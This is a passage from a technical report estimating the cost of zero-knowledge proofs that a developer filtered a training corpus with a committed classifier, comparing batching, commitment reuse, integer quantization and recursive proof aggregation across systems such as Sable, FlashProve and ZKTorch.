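| Checking | 5.8 million core-hours | 140,000 core-hours | 2.5 million core-hours |

The last two columns are rough extrapolations, and FlashProve would first need adapting to a different kind of network. Even so, they settle the question of the blocklist, because proving the classifier takes 0.23 to 1.5 seconds of GPU time per document, which is less compute than proving the keyword search takes.

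The verifier gains less from the smaller classifier. Even in the favourable case, the proofs take up more than 100 times as much space as the text. Checking them would cost about $6,000, but running the classifier on the whole corpus would take about 400 GPU-hours and cost $1,200 at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in training.

### How a commitment wears out

Each proof opens a few positions in the encoded weights, and these accumulate across proofs. In the example line 5 + 3x, anyone who has seen the values 8 and 11 at x = 1 and x = 2 can work out the secret numbers 5 and 3.

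Sable's proofs leak the weights in this way. The system encodes them in columns of up to 2^24 values, any half of which determine the rest, and each proof opens 153 random groups of four values in every column. After T proofs, someone who has collected them all has seen an expected share of

1 − e^(−153T / 2^22)

of such a column. This reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, enough for only 0.002% of the reference corpus.

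The usual remedy is to add random terms. Suppose the prover commits to 5 + 3x + rx² + sx³, with r and s chosen at random, and never opens the position x = 0. Any two values are then compatible with every possible pair of weights, so they reveal nothing about the weights. A third value reveals some information, and a fourth reveals both weights exactly. Adding more random terms allows more openings, but the commitment then takes more computation.

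Each FlashProve commitment hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches. With 24 documents in a batch, that is about 16.5 million documents, so the reference corpus would need 61 commitments. Even for Maverick, one machine could make all 61 in about 40 hours. A smaller classifier might leave room for more documents in each batch. If a witness one-sixth the size allowed 144 documents per batch, and the limit on batches stayed the same, 11 commitments would be enough.

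Two hiding commitments to the same weights look unrelated, so a developer could put the real classifier into 60 of the 61 commitments and a very lenient one into the last, then use the last for the documents it most wanted to keep. The developer therefore has to prove that all 61 contain the same weights. One way is to treat each set of weights as a polynomial and prove, without revealing any values, that all the polynomials agree at a random point chosen after the developer has published the commitments. If two sets differed, their polynomials would almost certainly disagree there. This takes only 60 comparisons, but without them the proofs would not show that the developer used one fixed classifier. FlashProve-Next avoids the problem by using a commitment that can be reused indefinitely.

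### How the chance of error adds up

Each additional proof raises the chance that at least one false proof passes. That chance is at most the sum of the chances for each proof. With Sable's soundness error of 2^-103, for example, the sum for a billion (about 2^30) proofs is about 2^-73, or one in 10^22.

This sum counts only one attempt per document. A dishonest developer can retry privately, but each hash is an attempt on only one document, so retries are no more dangerous with a billion documents than with one. The earlier bound for 2^70 hashes, less than one chance in eight billion, therefore covers all the proofs together.

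A programming mistake is a more realistic danger, because a flaw in the verifier could let through any number of false proofs. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped to build FlashProve, and its choices can be hard to audit. Partly for this reason, the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The Lean proofs cover a slow reference verifier. The faster verifier for everyday use is written in C++ and gave the same result as the reference on every test proof. However, as Pogorelec notes, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

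The prover has no such guarantees. A mistake in the prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak secrets, for instance through poor random numbers. A leak too small to matter in one proof might become serious over a billion proofs.

### The case for separate proofs

Separate proofs are bulky, but they let someone check a single document. Suppose a biologist suspects that the developer kept a particular paper on virus engineering. The developer can open that leaf and give her the matching proof. She can check both in less than half a minute, without seeing the rest of the corpus or relying on whoever checked the other proofs. If the classifier passed a paper it should have caught, she has found a fault in the classifier that no proof about arithmetic would reveal.

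The work is also easy to split and restart. A batch takes less than four minutes even with Maverick, so a machine failure loses only minutes of work. With 1,000 GPUs, the proofs for the smaller classifier would take between three and seventeen days. If a proof is invalid, the developer knows which document it concerns and can redo the proof or discard the document.

Separate proofs can also be reused when the corpus changes. Developers keep much of their text from one model to the next, and a document's old proof stays valid as long as its commitment, the classifier and the threshold are the same. A developer that adds 50 million pages to the reference corpus has to prove only those pages. Changing the classifier or making the threshold stricter requires new proofs for every document.

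Auditing a single document is the only task that needs one proof per document. If each proof covered a thousand documents, a developer could restart failed work, replace bad proofs and add new pages almost as easily. The developer would also send only one thousandth as many proofs, though how much storage and checking this saves depends on how much larger each proof becomes.

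## Many documents in one proof: Sable

Every document in the corpus goes through the same classifier, so a proof that covers many documents at once can share work among them. The developer opens its commitment to the weights once for the whole batch, the verifier needs only one description of the classifier, and the same random challenges test all the documents together. The proof could share far less if each document had its own program.

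### One check for a stack of documents

Suppose a tiny classifier has two secret weights, 2 and 5. It turns each document into two numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds the results. A document with the numbers (3, 1) scores 6 + 5 = 11, and one with (4, 2) scores 8 + 10 = 18. To check both scores at once, the verifier picks a random number r and mixes the two documents in the proportions 1 − r and r. With r = 7, and arithmetic modulo 101 as before, the mixed document is

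−6 × (3, 1) + 7 × (4, 2) = (10, 8),

and the mixed score is −6 × 11 + 7 × 18 = 60. The weights give 10 × 2 + 8 × 5 = 60, so the check passes. If the prover had claimed 19 for the second document, the mixed score would be 67 and the check would fail. Only r = 0 would have hidden the error.

Four documents need two random numbers, r and s, and are combined in the proportions (1 − r)(1 − s), r(1 − s), (1 − r)s and rs. Each doubling of the batch adds one random number, so a billion documents need only 30.

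In a real classifier, the developer stacks B documents of 1,000 tokens into one table X with 1,000 × B rows of 1,024 numbers, and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The verifier checks this product as it would for a single document, except that its random mixture now covers the rows of all the documents. Each sum still has 1,024 terms, so this sumcheck takes ten rounds for any B. Between the matrix products, the network rounds numbers and applies functions to every row. The sumchecks for those steps run over the rows, so each doubling of B adds one round to them. Lookups take more rounds because Sable adds up their fractions in a tree, and a tree with n levels needs n(n + 1)/2 rounds.

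Stacking saves the prover much less than the verifier. To mix the rows, the prover has to read all of X, about a million numbers per document, and all of W, about another million. For this matrix, it reads 48 million numbers to prove 24 documents separately and 25 million to prove them as a stack. It always has to read the million numbers in each document's own rows, so stacking can at most halve its extra work on this matrix. Stacking saves no lookups, since each document needs its own.

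Thaler (2013), in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*, proved a general version of this for any computation of S additions and multiplications, arranged in d layers and run on B inputs. The verifier first works out how the steps connect, which takes time proportional to S, regardless of B. The length of the messages grows with d × log(BS). If S is a billion, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 30 for one document and 60 for a billion documents, so the messages only double in length. The prover's time grows with B × S × log S, which is the time for one proof multiplied by the number of inputs.

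Thaler gives the example of a query that counts how many people in a database have some property, which is close to counting the documents that score above a threshold. In his protocol the verifier reads all the inputs. She can't do this when the corpus is secret, so the prover has to open the mixed value of the documents from a commitment.

All the documents in a batch must also be fixed before the verifier picks her random numbers. Thaler points out that if the parties check the copies one after another with the same random numbers, the prover knows those numbers from the second copy onwards and can cheat. A developer therefore can't add a forgotten document to a finished batch and has to include it in another.

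### How much time a batch saves

Solberg tested Sable on three open language models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using one graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory. Each model was tested with one sequence of 4,096 tokens in a proof and with four such sequences in a proof. The last three columns of the table were calculated by drawing a straight line through each pair of times.

| Model | One sequence | Four sequences | Fixed time per proof | Time per sequence | Largest possible saving |
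|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s | 253.1 s | 39 s | 53.5 s | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 121.8 s | 485.7 s | 0.5 s | 121.3 s | under 1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.7 s | 181.9 s | 52.3 s | 32.4 s | 62% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, increasing the batch size would reduce the time per sequence from 92.5 seconds towards 53.5, a saving of at most about 42%. A batch of four already takes only 63.3 seconds per sequence. Under this timing model, a batch of B sequences achieves 1 − 1/B of the possible saving, so batches larger than a few dozen would save little more time.

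The results for the other two models suggest that the 42% figure does not generalise well. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses about a tenth of its weights for each token, but the proof still has to open the commitment to all of them, which makes the shared part large. Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing. With four sequences it lacked the memory for one of Sable's optimisations, but that accounts for only a few percent, and Solberg did not find the rest of the cause.

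Solberg attributes the saving on Qwen2.5-32B to the sequences sharing the weights, the lookup table and the final opening of the commitments, and to bigger batches using the graphics card better. His figures suggest that the better use of the card matters more. Before building Sable, he estimated its running time by counting operations, which gave 37.7 seconds for one sequence and 146.4 for four. A line through those two estimates puts the fixed time, which the sequences share, at only 1.5 seconds. The count was reasonably accurate in other respects, coming within 5% of the number of intermediate values that Sable commits to.

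The hardware is therefore probably doing little for much of the 39 seconds. In profiled runs with one sequence, the card was idle for 0.33 seconds of the 1.57 it spent on each layer. With four sequences, it was idle for 0.46 seconds of 4.15. Even when busy, the card runs thousands of rounds per layer that are too small to use more than a fraction of its capacity.

The reference classifier is about eighty times smaller than Qwen2.5-32B, so a proof for one 1,000-token document would leave a modern card mostly unused. Batching should therefore save a larger share than 42% for this classifier, as it does for the short texts in FlashProve's batches, but the gain stops growing once the card is full. Rewriting the software to handle small proofs better would reduce the gain from batching.

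In VeriLoRA, a system that proves one fine-tuning step, the fixed weights account for a smaller share of the proving time as texts get longer. Xia and colleagues timed it on a 7-billion-parameter model with texts of 64 to 2,048 tokens. Opening the commitments to the weights took about 11.5 seconds at every length, while opening the intermediate values took 6.2 seconds for the shortest text and 54.6 for the longest. Combined with the share of total time they report for openings, these times imply that the weights took up about 30% of the proving time at 64 tokens and less than 5% at 2,048.

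Comparing a longer text to a larger batch suggests that sharing the weights helps a great deal with documents of a few sentences but only modestly with documents of a thousand tokens or more. The comparison is inexact because the computation for attention, the step in which tokens are compared with one another, grows with the square of the text's length.

Batching also speeds up the plain computation. Solberg's software for running the integer model took 1.86 seconds for one sequence and 5.60 for four, or a quarter less time per sequence. Proving time per sequence fell by almost a third, so the proving overhead fell only from 50 to 45 times the plain computation.

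Batching helps the verifier more. Going from one sequence to four increased the proof from 134.8 to 239.0 mebibytes and the checking time from 18.8 to 26.8 seconds, so each extra sequence added about 35 mebibytes and 2.7 seconds. This is far from the logarithmic growth in Thaler's theorem. Sable's small prime limits each committed column to 2^23 numbers, so the larger batch needed 59,100 columns instead of 32,600, and each proof opens values in all of them. The 35 mebibytes added per sequence is about 2,000 times the size of the sequence's text, so proving a whole corpus would require a further step to compress the proofs.

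### What limits the size of a batch

The first limit is memory. Solberg puts the witness for 16,384 tokens at several terabytes, far more than any card can hold. Sable therefore works through the model one layer at a time:

1. It runs the model forward, commits to the intermediate values of each layer, counts the lookups, and keeps only the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.
2. Once it has committed to every layer, it hashes the commitments to get the random challenges. It can't prove any layer earlier, because the challenges have to depend on all of them.
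3. It goes backward from the output to the text. At each layer it rebuilds the intermediate values from the saved numbers and proves that they are correct.
4. It rebuilds each layer once more to open the positions that the final random checks select.

Rebuilding is cheap. It takes 42 milliseconds per layer for 4,096 tokens, or less than three seconds for all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B.

Even so, one layer's values for the whole batch have to fit on the card. Sable's peak memory use on the card was 36.8 gibibytes with one sequence and 63.5 with four, or about 9 more for each added sequence. At that rate eight sequences would need 99 gibibytes, and the card has 96 gigabytes. When Solberg tried eight, the proof ran out of memory. The host computer's main memory use also rises, from 101 gibibytes with one sequence to 155 with four.

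Xia and colleagues' measurements of other systems show the same pattern, in which memory determines whether a batch can be proved but has little effect on how long the proof takes. A fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 gigabytes, too much for a 40-gigabyte card, but finished in 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one. In the cases they measured, moving data between memories took at most 8% of the proving time.

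A smaller classifier leaves room for more documents. If its layers are 1,024 numbers wide, compared with 5,120 for Qwen2.5-32B, the same card might hold five times as many tokens, or about 80 documents of the reference corpus. The prover would then get almost all of the saving that batching can give, but the verifier would still have to check about 12 million proofs.

Lookups are a smaller obstacle. One check has to cover fewer lookups than the prime, which is about 2.1 billion here. Qwen2.5-32B needs about 26 million lookups per token, so a text of 81 tokens reaches that limit. Sable therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2^30, about half the limit. Each chunk needs its own committed list of how often it used each of the table's 2^26 rows. One sequence took 103 chunks and four took 416. In a full chunk, the list adds only one number for every 16 lookups, so splitting adds little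 overhead, but the overhead grows in proportion to the batch size.

Batching also means that if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range in one document, the prover can't complete the proof for any document in the batch. Solberg tested 3,464 ordinary texts and 160 sequences designed to provoke such failures, and found none. The true failure rate for ordinary texts could still be as high as one in 1,150 (at 95% confidence), which would mean 870,000 failing documents in the reference corpus. But the developer runs the integer classifier on every document before proving anything, so it can find the failures then and leave those documents out of the batches.

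Sable's times do not include the work of keeping texts secret. Its verifier needs every text in the batch, and the proof exposes intermediate values from all of them, so Solberg recommends batching texts only when one verifier is entitled to see them all. A proof about a secret corpus would need both commitments that hide their contents and random terms that mask the prover's messages. Solberg describes these as standard techniques, but he has not yet built them into Sable.

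### Documents of unequal length

Sable's batched statement requires all the documents in a batch to have the same length, which is the simplest case for stacking. Web pages, however, range from a few words to the length of a book. Suppose a batch holds four documents of 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,300 tokens, or 4,000 in total. If the developer pads each one to the length of the longest, the prover has to process 9,200 tokens, more than twice the original number.

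Sorting the corpus by length removes most of this waste. Sable handles attention in tiles of 128 by 128 tokens, so it is natural to pad each document to the next multiple of 128. This adds 64 tokens on average, about 6% for a document of 1,000. A billion documents are enough to fill batches at every common length. But anyone who knows which documents are in a batch also knows the length of each to within 128 tokens.

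Padding also gives the developer a way to cheat. The classifier has to ignore the padding, or the verdict would depend on how the developer formed the batches. But if the developer chooses where the padding starts, it can label a hazardous last paragraph as padding. The proof must therefore show that the padding begins exactly where the committed document ends.

The developer could instead pack several short documents into one long sequence. It must then block attention between them, or a harmless document could change another document's score. Blocking also makes the proof faster. Sable took 253 seconds for four sequences of 4,096 tokens but 397.5 seconds for one sequence of 16,384, which has the same number of tokens but four times as many pairs to compare. If that explains the whole difference, attention takes about 48 of the 253 seconds. Replacing each of the four sequences with four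 separate documents of 1,024 tokens would cut this to about 12 seconds, and the total to about 217 seconds for 16 documents.

The pattern of blocked pairs shows where each document starts and ends. In Sable this pattern is public, so the verifier can work it out herself with little computation. Hiding it would require adding it to the witness, along with an extra condition for every pair of tokens. Sable also covers only models in which a token cannot attend to later ones. A classifier that reads in both directions, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, would have about twice as many pairs, though Solberg expects other attention patterns to change only the list of tiles.

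Cutting off the end of documents longer than the classifier's window takes the least compute, but it leaves part of the text unscored. Splitting them, as *Deep Ignorance* does, is better and suits batching, because the parts can go into different batches. Each batch's proof shows that its parts passed, and the developer must then show only that the parts together make up the whole committed document.

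### The integer classifier as the official filter

Proving ordinary floating-point arithmetic would be extremely slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) estimated the proving time for the main matrix products in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model. For a single token, the floating-point version would take about 34 hours, while the integer version took 95 seconds. They extrapolated the floating-point figure from proofs of only eight columns of each product, but an error in that step could hardly explain a factor of nearly 1,300.

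Sable's integer model keeps its main running values as 24-bit integers and rounds them to 8 bits before each matrix product. Suppose a row contains 300, −41 and 1,000. Sable divides the row by the smallest power of two that brings every number between −127 and 127. Dividing by 4 would turn 1,000 into 250, which is too large, so Sable divides by 8 and gets 38, −5 and 125 after rounding. If the weights are 2, 3 and −1, the sum is 76 − 15 − 125 = −64, and multiplying by 8 restores the scale to give −512. The exact answer is −523, so the result is slightly off, but it is the same on every machine and in whatever order the hardware adds the terms.

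The proof has to show that the prover used the smallest power of two that works. Dividing by 512 would turn the row into 1, 0 and 2, destroying most of the information. A dishonest prover could use such rounding to push a document below the threshold. Solberg tested such a forgery on a small model. With a weaker version of the check, the forgery passed and changed every token the model generated.

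Rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the original's. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Conventional 8-bit versions lost much less accuracy. More than a third of the gap in perplexity came from rounding the numbers that attention compares, and Solberg estimates that using 12 bits for each of these numbers would make proofs 30% to 68% slower. On the two Qwen3 models, he closed between a quarter and a half of the gap by choosing the scales more carefully, which added no work for the prover.

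Yoon and colleagues got worse results with 8-bit arithmetic. In their tests of nine models, rounding the weights to 8 bits did little harm, but rounding the intermediate values to 8 bits made the perplexity of most models more than ten times worse. Most models needed 12 or 14 bits. The results probably differ because Yoon and colleagues fixed each scale in advance, whereas Sable chooses a new one for each row and proves the choice. Sable also rotates the model's internal coordinates beforehand, which spreads unusually large values over many positions.

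The worst failures came from a lookup table for the inverse square root, which many models use to rescale each row by its overall size. In one 7-billion-parameter model, the inputs to this function ranged from 0 to about 65,000, and a table with 65,536 evenly spaced entries mapped two-thirds of them to the entry for zero. Perplexity rose about 1,500-fold. A table with 2^24 entries brought it almost all the way back down. Sable avoids the problem by first scaling each input into a narrow range, much as scientific notation does.

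Larger tables make a single proof slower. When Yoon and colleagues enlarged two other tables in a small model from 2^16 to 2^24 entries, proving time rose from 103 to 266 seconds. Much of this time depends on the size of the table rather than the number of lookups, so a batch can spread it over many documents. Using more bits elsewhere hardly changed their proving times, as long as the sums stayed below the prime. A developer should therefore give the classifier as much precision as the field allows before accepting a loss of accuracy.

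It is uncertain how much accuracy a filter would lose from rounding. A filter only keeps or removes each document, so rounding matters mainly for documents near the threshold, but the errors can be large. On multiple-choice questions, Solberg found that rounding typically shifted the log-odds between the two most likely answers by 1.8 to 2.3, although two of his three models did not yet have the better scales. A shift of 2 could make a document that the original classifier rates 7% likely to be hazardous look only 1% likely, and a filter using the threshold from *Deep Ignorance* might then keep it.

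The developer avoids any mismatch by using the integer classifier as the official filter, so the proof covers exactly the computation that decided which documents to remove. Before the filtering run, if the converted classifier misses too many labelled hazards, the developer can train it a little further with the rounding in place or set a stricter threshold.

Solberg's software took 38.8 seconds to read 32 prompts of 4,096 tokens with the integer version, while a standard program took 23.2 seconds with the 16-bit original. At the same ratio, the filtering run for the reference classifier would take about 670 GPU-hours instead of 400, a small increase compared with the compute any proof would need.

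A developer that wants to keep its floating-point filter can run it alongside the integer classifier and remove every document that either one flags. The developer can then prove that every retained document passed the integer classifier, but it can't prove that documents flagged only by the floating-point filter had to be removed.

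## Turning a billion proofs into one: ZKTorch and Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Even with 80 documents in each proof, the verifier of the reference corpus would have to download and check about 12 million proofs. Instead, the developer can check the proofs itself and prove that it did, a technique cryptographers call recursion. Checking a proof is a computation like any other, so a prover can make a proof about it, and the new proof replaces the ones it covers.

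### Eight proofs in a tree

Suppose the developer has eight leaf proofs, P1 to P8, each covering some of the documents.

1. It runs the verifier's program on P1 and P2 and proves that the program accepted both. It does the same for P3 and P4, P5 and P6, and P7 and P8, which leaves four proofs.
2. It proves that the program accepted the first two of these four, and then does the same for the other two. Two proofs are left.
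3. It proves that the program accepted these two. The verifier receives only this last proof.

Each merge also checks that both halves used the same classifier and threshold, and it hashes their Merkle roots together so the final proof refers to the whole corpus.

The leaf proofs are now part of the witness. If the last proof is zero-knowledge, the leaves don't have to be, because no outsider sees them. For the same reason, there would no longer be a limit on how many times Sable's commitment to the weights could be used.

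The last proof covers two runs of the verifier's program, so its size is the same whether there are eight leaves below it or a billion, as long as all the merge proofs have the same format. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* for a training run in which each step gets its own proof. Their final proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

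Recursion removes nearly all of the verifier's work, but it doesn't reduce the prover's total work, which still grows with the number of leaves. The developer has to make all n leaf proofs and then join them in pairs, which takes n − 1 merges. If a leaf takes 90 seconds and a merge takes 10, eight leaves take 8 × 90 + 7 × 10 = 790 seconds on one machine. On eight machines they take 120 seconds, because the leaf proofs can run in parallel, and so can the merges at each level. Sixteen leaves take 1,590 seconds on one machine, about twice as long as eight, but 130 seconds on sixteen machines.

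Merging more than two proofs at a time reduces the extra work. Every proof except the last is checked once inside another proof, so the tree above requires 14 checks (eight leaves, then four merge proofs, then two). Merging all eight leaves at once would require eight checks but more memory.

### Folding

Proving that a verifier accepted a proof can take a lot of computation. Folding postpones most of that computation by combining two claims of the same form into one claim of that form, without checking either.

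Suppose a network computes 3 × 4 = 12 and 5 × 2 = 10. To fold these, the prover multiplies the first claim by a random number r and adds the second. With r = 7, the factors become 7 × 3 + 5 = 26 and 7 × 4 + 2 = 30, and the result becomes 7 × 12 + 10 = 94. But 26 × 30 is 780, because multiplying two sums creates extra terms. Folding schemes therefore use a looser form of the claim,

a × b = u × c + e,

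where an ordinary multiplication has u = 1 and e = 0. The folded claim has u = 7 × 1 + 1 = 8, and since 8 × 94 = 752, e has to be 28. This is 7 times the number 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 − 12 − 10 = 4, which the prover must announce before it learns r.

If the prover had claimed that 5 × 2 = 11, e would have to be 3r − 1. But r times the number the prover announced in advance equals 3r − 1 for at most one value of r, so the folded claim is almost certainly false too. The prover can keep folding in more claims, and only the final folded claim needs a full check.

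In practice the numbers are secret, so the prover folds commitments to them. This requires the sum of two commitments to be a commitment to the sum of the two values. Some commitments based on elliptic curves have this property, but the hash-based ones in Sable and FlashProve don't, so this kind of folding can't simply be added to those systems.

### ZKTorch

*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses folding within a single run of a neural network. It breaks the network into as many as 100,000 basic operations of 20 types, such as additions, matrix products and table lookups. It proves each operation with a protocol designed for its type, then folds together the proofs of the same type. Folding works for 13 of the 20 types.

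ZKTorch builds on a folding scheme called Mira, which can only add one fresh proof at a time to a running total. ZKTorch generalises Mira so that any two running totals can be combined, which lets the prover fold in a tree. The number of folds stays the same, but many can now run at once. On a server with 64 threads, the time to prove GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, fell from 8,663 to 1,398 seconds. The time for BERT, a much smaller model, fell only from 1,118 to 880 seconds.

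| Model | Parameters | Input | Proving | Proof size | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 1 token | 880 s | 4.88 MB | 27 s |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 2 tokens | 1,398 s | 6.54 MB | 63 s |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | 1 token | 2,646 s | 22.85 MB | 100 s |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | one small image | 6,271 s | 85 KB | 63 s |
| RetinaNet | 34 million | one large image | 53,052 s | 99 KB | 1,171 s |
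| 3D-UNet | 19 million | one 3D scan | 568,543 s | 1.4 MB | 14,406 s |

Folding keeps the proofs small. Proving RetinaNet takes more than eight times as long as proving ResNet-50, but the proof is only 16% larger. The language models have larger proofs, probably because they depend more on operations that can't be folded. One of these is finding the largest number in a row, which ZKTorch does whenever it computes attention.

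The proof for the 3D scan would fit on a floppy disk but takes four hours to check. Across the table, checking takes between 1% and 5% as long as proving, probably because the verifier has to confirm that the prover did each fold correctly, so her work grows with the number of folds. This would be too slow for a corpus. If proving took 400,000 GPU-hours, checking at 1% would take 4,000, ten times as long as running the classifier on every document. A developer who used folding would therefore also want a recursive proof that all the folds were correct.

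ZKTorch is too slow to use here. At the 880 seconds it takes for BERT, one server would need 28,000 years to prove a billion documents, even with only one token per document. ZKTorch also never folds proofs from different inputs, though nothing in the method seems to prevent it, since every document goes through the same operations.

ZKTorch's commitments also depend on a secret number that several parties generate jointly and must then destroy. Anyone who recovered it could forge proofs. The setup is safe if at least one participant is honest, so rival governments could each take part and trust the result. A large quantum computer would break the commitments even if the secret had been destroyed.

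### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports merging proofs in a tree with 10,000 leaves. The system proves that a developer fine-tuned a language model on a committed dataset according to stated rules. Training changes only small matrices added to the frozen original weights, which keeps each step's proof manageable. Each step's proof contains fingerprints of the model before and after the step, and each merge checks that the earlier part of the run ends with the same model the later part starts from. A filter doesn't need this check because no document's score depends on another's.

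In the main configuration, with texts of 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds and produced a 220-kilobyte proof. Four GPUs merged 10,000 of these proofs into a 2.6-megabyte proof in 8.7 minutes. The final proof for the whole run was 4.1 megabytes and took 181 milliseconds to check. Without merging, the 10,000 proofs would have totaled 2.2 gigabytes and taken 76 seconds to check.

Four GPUs running for 8.7 minutes use 2,088 GPU-seconds, or about 0.21 GPU-seconds per leaf. At that rate, merging 10^9 leaves would take about 58,000 GPU-hours. Putting 80 documents in each leaf would reduce this to about 725 GPU-hours.

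These figures warrant more caution than the others because the paper omits details needed to reproduce them. It doesn't name the language model or the proof software, which it describes only as "a modern SNARK/STARK stack with native recursion". It also reports 10,000 steps per epoch (one pass through the training data), but the main dataset has 200,000 examples, which at 64 examples per step would take 3,125 steps.

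It is also suspicious that the main configuration meets every target Akgül and colleagues set in advance: under 20 seconds per step, and at most 250 kilobytes per leaf, 15 minutes for merging, 5 megabytes for the final proof and 200 milliseconds to check it. The proofs also grow as they are merged up the tree, although according to the paper's own analysis an aggregate should be only a small constant factor larger than a single proof. The figure of 58,000 GPU-hours is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

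### What recursion would add to Sable

Solberg's measurements of Sable are a better basis for an estimate because he describes the verifier's work operation by operation. To check a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the verifier hashes 4.2 million blocks of 64 bytes. A processor does this quickly, but it is awkward to prove because the hash function, BLAKE3, mixes 32-bit words by comparing them bit by bit, which has no simple equivalent in field arithmetic. Sable's circuit splits each word into bytes and looks up the result for each pair of bytes in a table. Each block adds 5,344 numbers to the witness.

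At 2.8 microseconds per block, proving the hashing takes about 12 seconds, which adds 13% to a leaf proof of 92.5 seconds. Solberg also measured 1.3 microseconds per block when proving about 260,000 blocks together, and at that rate the hashing would add 5.5 seconds, or 6%. The verifier also does 11 million multiplications in the extended field. He estimates that the whole first level of recursion takes about 10% as long as the leaf proof, but this estimate relies on the same operation count that gave a far too low figure for Sable's own proving time.

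The share would be much higher if he hadn't first simplified the verifier, which originally hashed 17.8 million blocks. Part of the reduction came from no longer hashing data that arrives after the last random challenge, since no challenge depends on it. With a hash function designed for field arithmetic, recursion would take several times less computation still, but the proof's security would then also depend on that newer function.

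Most of Sable's recursion doesn't exist yet. Solberg has built and tested the hashing circuit. He still needs:

- circuits for the arithmetic in the extended field
- a program that turns a run of the verifier into a witness
- a way to cut that witness into pieces of fixed size
- the upper levels of the tree, including the zero-knowledge ones and a last level designed for short proofs.

### How large a leaf should be

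Recursion adds so little to Sable's proofs because the model is large. A smaller model takes much less time to prove, but the verifier's work doesn't shrink as much. In Solberg's test with a longer text, the witness grew 5.4-fold while the hashing grew only 2.2-fold.

The reference classifier would have an eightieth of the weights and a fifth of the width of Qwen2.5-32B, which implies about 20 layers instead of 64 and a sixteenth as many intermediate values per token. The witness for a 1,000-token document would then be about 64 times smaller than Solberg's. If proving time falls in proportion and the hashing follows the same pattern, the costs are roughly as follows.

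| | One document per leaf | 80 documents per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the reference corpus | 10^9 | 12.5 million |
| Proving one leaf | 1.45 s | 116 s |
| Blocks hashed to check it | 0.6 million | 4.7 million |
| Proving that hashing | 0.8 to 1.7 s | 6 to 13 s |
| Proving the hashing for all leaves | 220,000 to 470,000 GPU-hours | 21,000 to 46,000 GPU-hours |

Recursion could take more compute than the leaf proofs if each leaf holds one document, but it adds 5% to 11% when each leaf holds 80. The table extrapolates from two measurements and omits the field arithmetic and the upper levels, but the columns differ by a factor of ten, so some error wouldn't change the conclusion.

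The developer should therefore put as many documents in a leaf as the graphics card can hold. Leaves larger than that save little more, and each failure loses more work. A leaf of 80 documents takes about two minutes, so losing one matters little.

The type of proof matters as much as the size of the leaf. The step proofs of Akgül and colleagues take 7.6 milliseconds to check, so merging them can take little compute. Sable's take 19 seconds because its design, with a small prime field and many hashes, favors fast proving. A common compromise is to use proofs that are fast to generate but bulky at the bottom of the tree, and slower, compact ones at the top, where there are few. Abbaszadeh and colleagues instead designed the leaf proofs and the recursion together, and their prover was 43 times faster than one using generic recursive proofs.

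The tree's depth is also limited. Sable's soundness error allows up to four levels of recursion if the total error is to stay below 2^-100. Four levels of pairwise merging would cover only 16 leaves. To cover 12.5 million, each merge would have to combine about 60 proofs, or the developer would have to use stricter settings, which require more hashing at every level.

### Ethereum as a yardstick

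Blockchains are the largest regular use of recursive proving. Ethereum, a public ledger that also runs programs, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and thousands of computers normally rerun every transaction to check the result. A proof would let them check the block without rerunning it. The prover splits the block's computation into pieces, proves each piece, and merges the proofs by recursion.

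This has become fast and cheap. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that within nine months the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, 2026) reports an average of 5.0 seconds per block on four consumer graphics cards, with proofs under 300 kilobytes. In October 2026 the company behind the ZKsync network said it had proved 7,200 consecutive blocks, a day's worth, on a single GPU, 99% of them in under ten seconds each (EconoTimes, *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*, 2026).

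The volume of proofs is still modest. ethpanda's *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗?* counts more than 250,000 block proofs in 2025 and reports that the cost per proof fell from $1.69 to less than a cent over the year. In 2026 the Ethereum Foundation began paying four teams to prove one block in ten on their own hardware. A trial on a test network has produced another 36,000 proofs, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) notes that the computers in the trial still rerun the transactions too. According to The Block's *'It's really not just a blockchain anymore'* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin expects recursive proofs to become part of the network's rules only after the upgrade planned for 2027.

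At Sun's speed a block takes 20 GPU-seconds, so proving every Ethereum block for a year would take about 15,000 GPU-hours. Proving the reference classifier on the whole corpus with FlashProve was estimated to take 64,000 to 410,000 GPU-hours, enough to prove between 4 and 28 years of Ethereum blocks. A large AI developer has enough GPUs for that. Merging the proofs in a tree would be new, though, because each Ethereum block has its own proof and nobody needs to merge millions of them.

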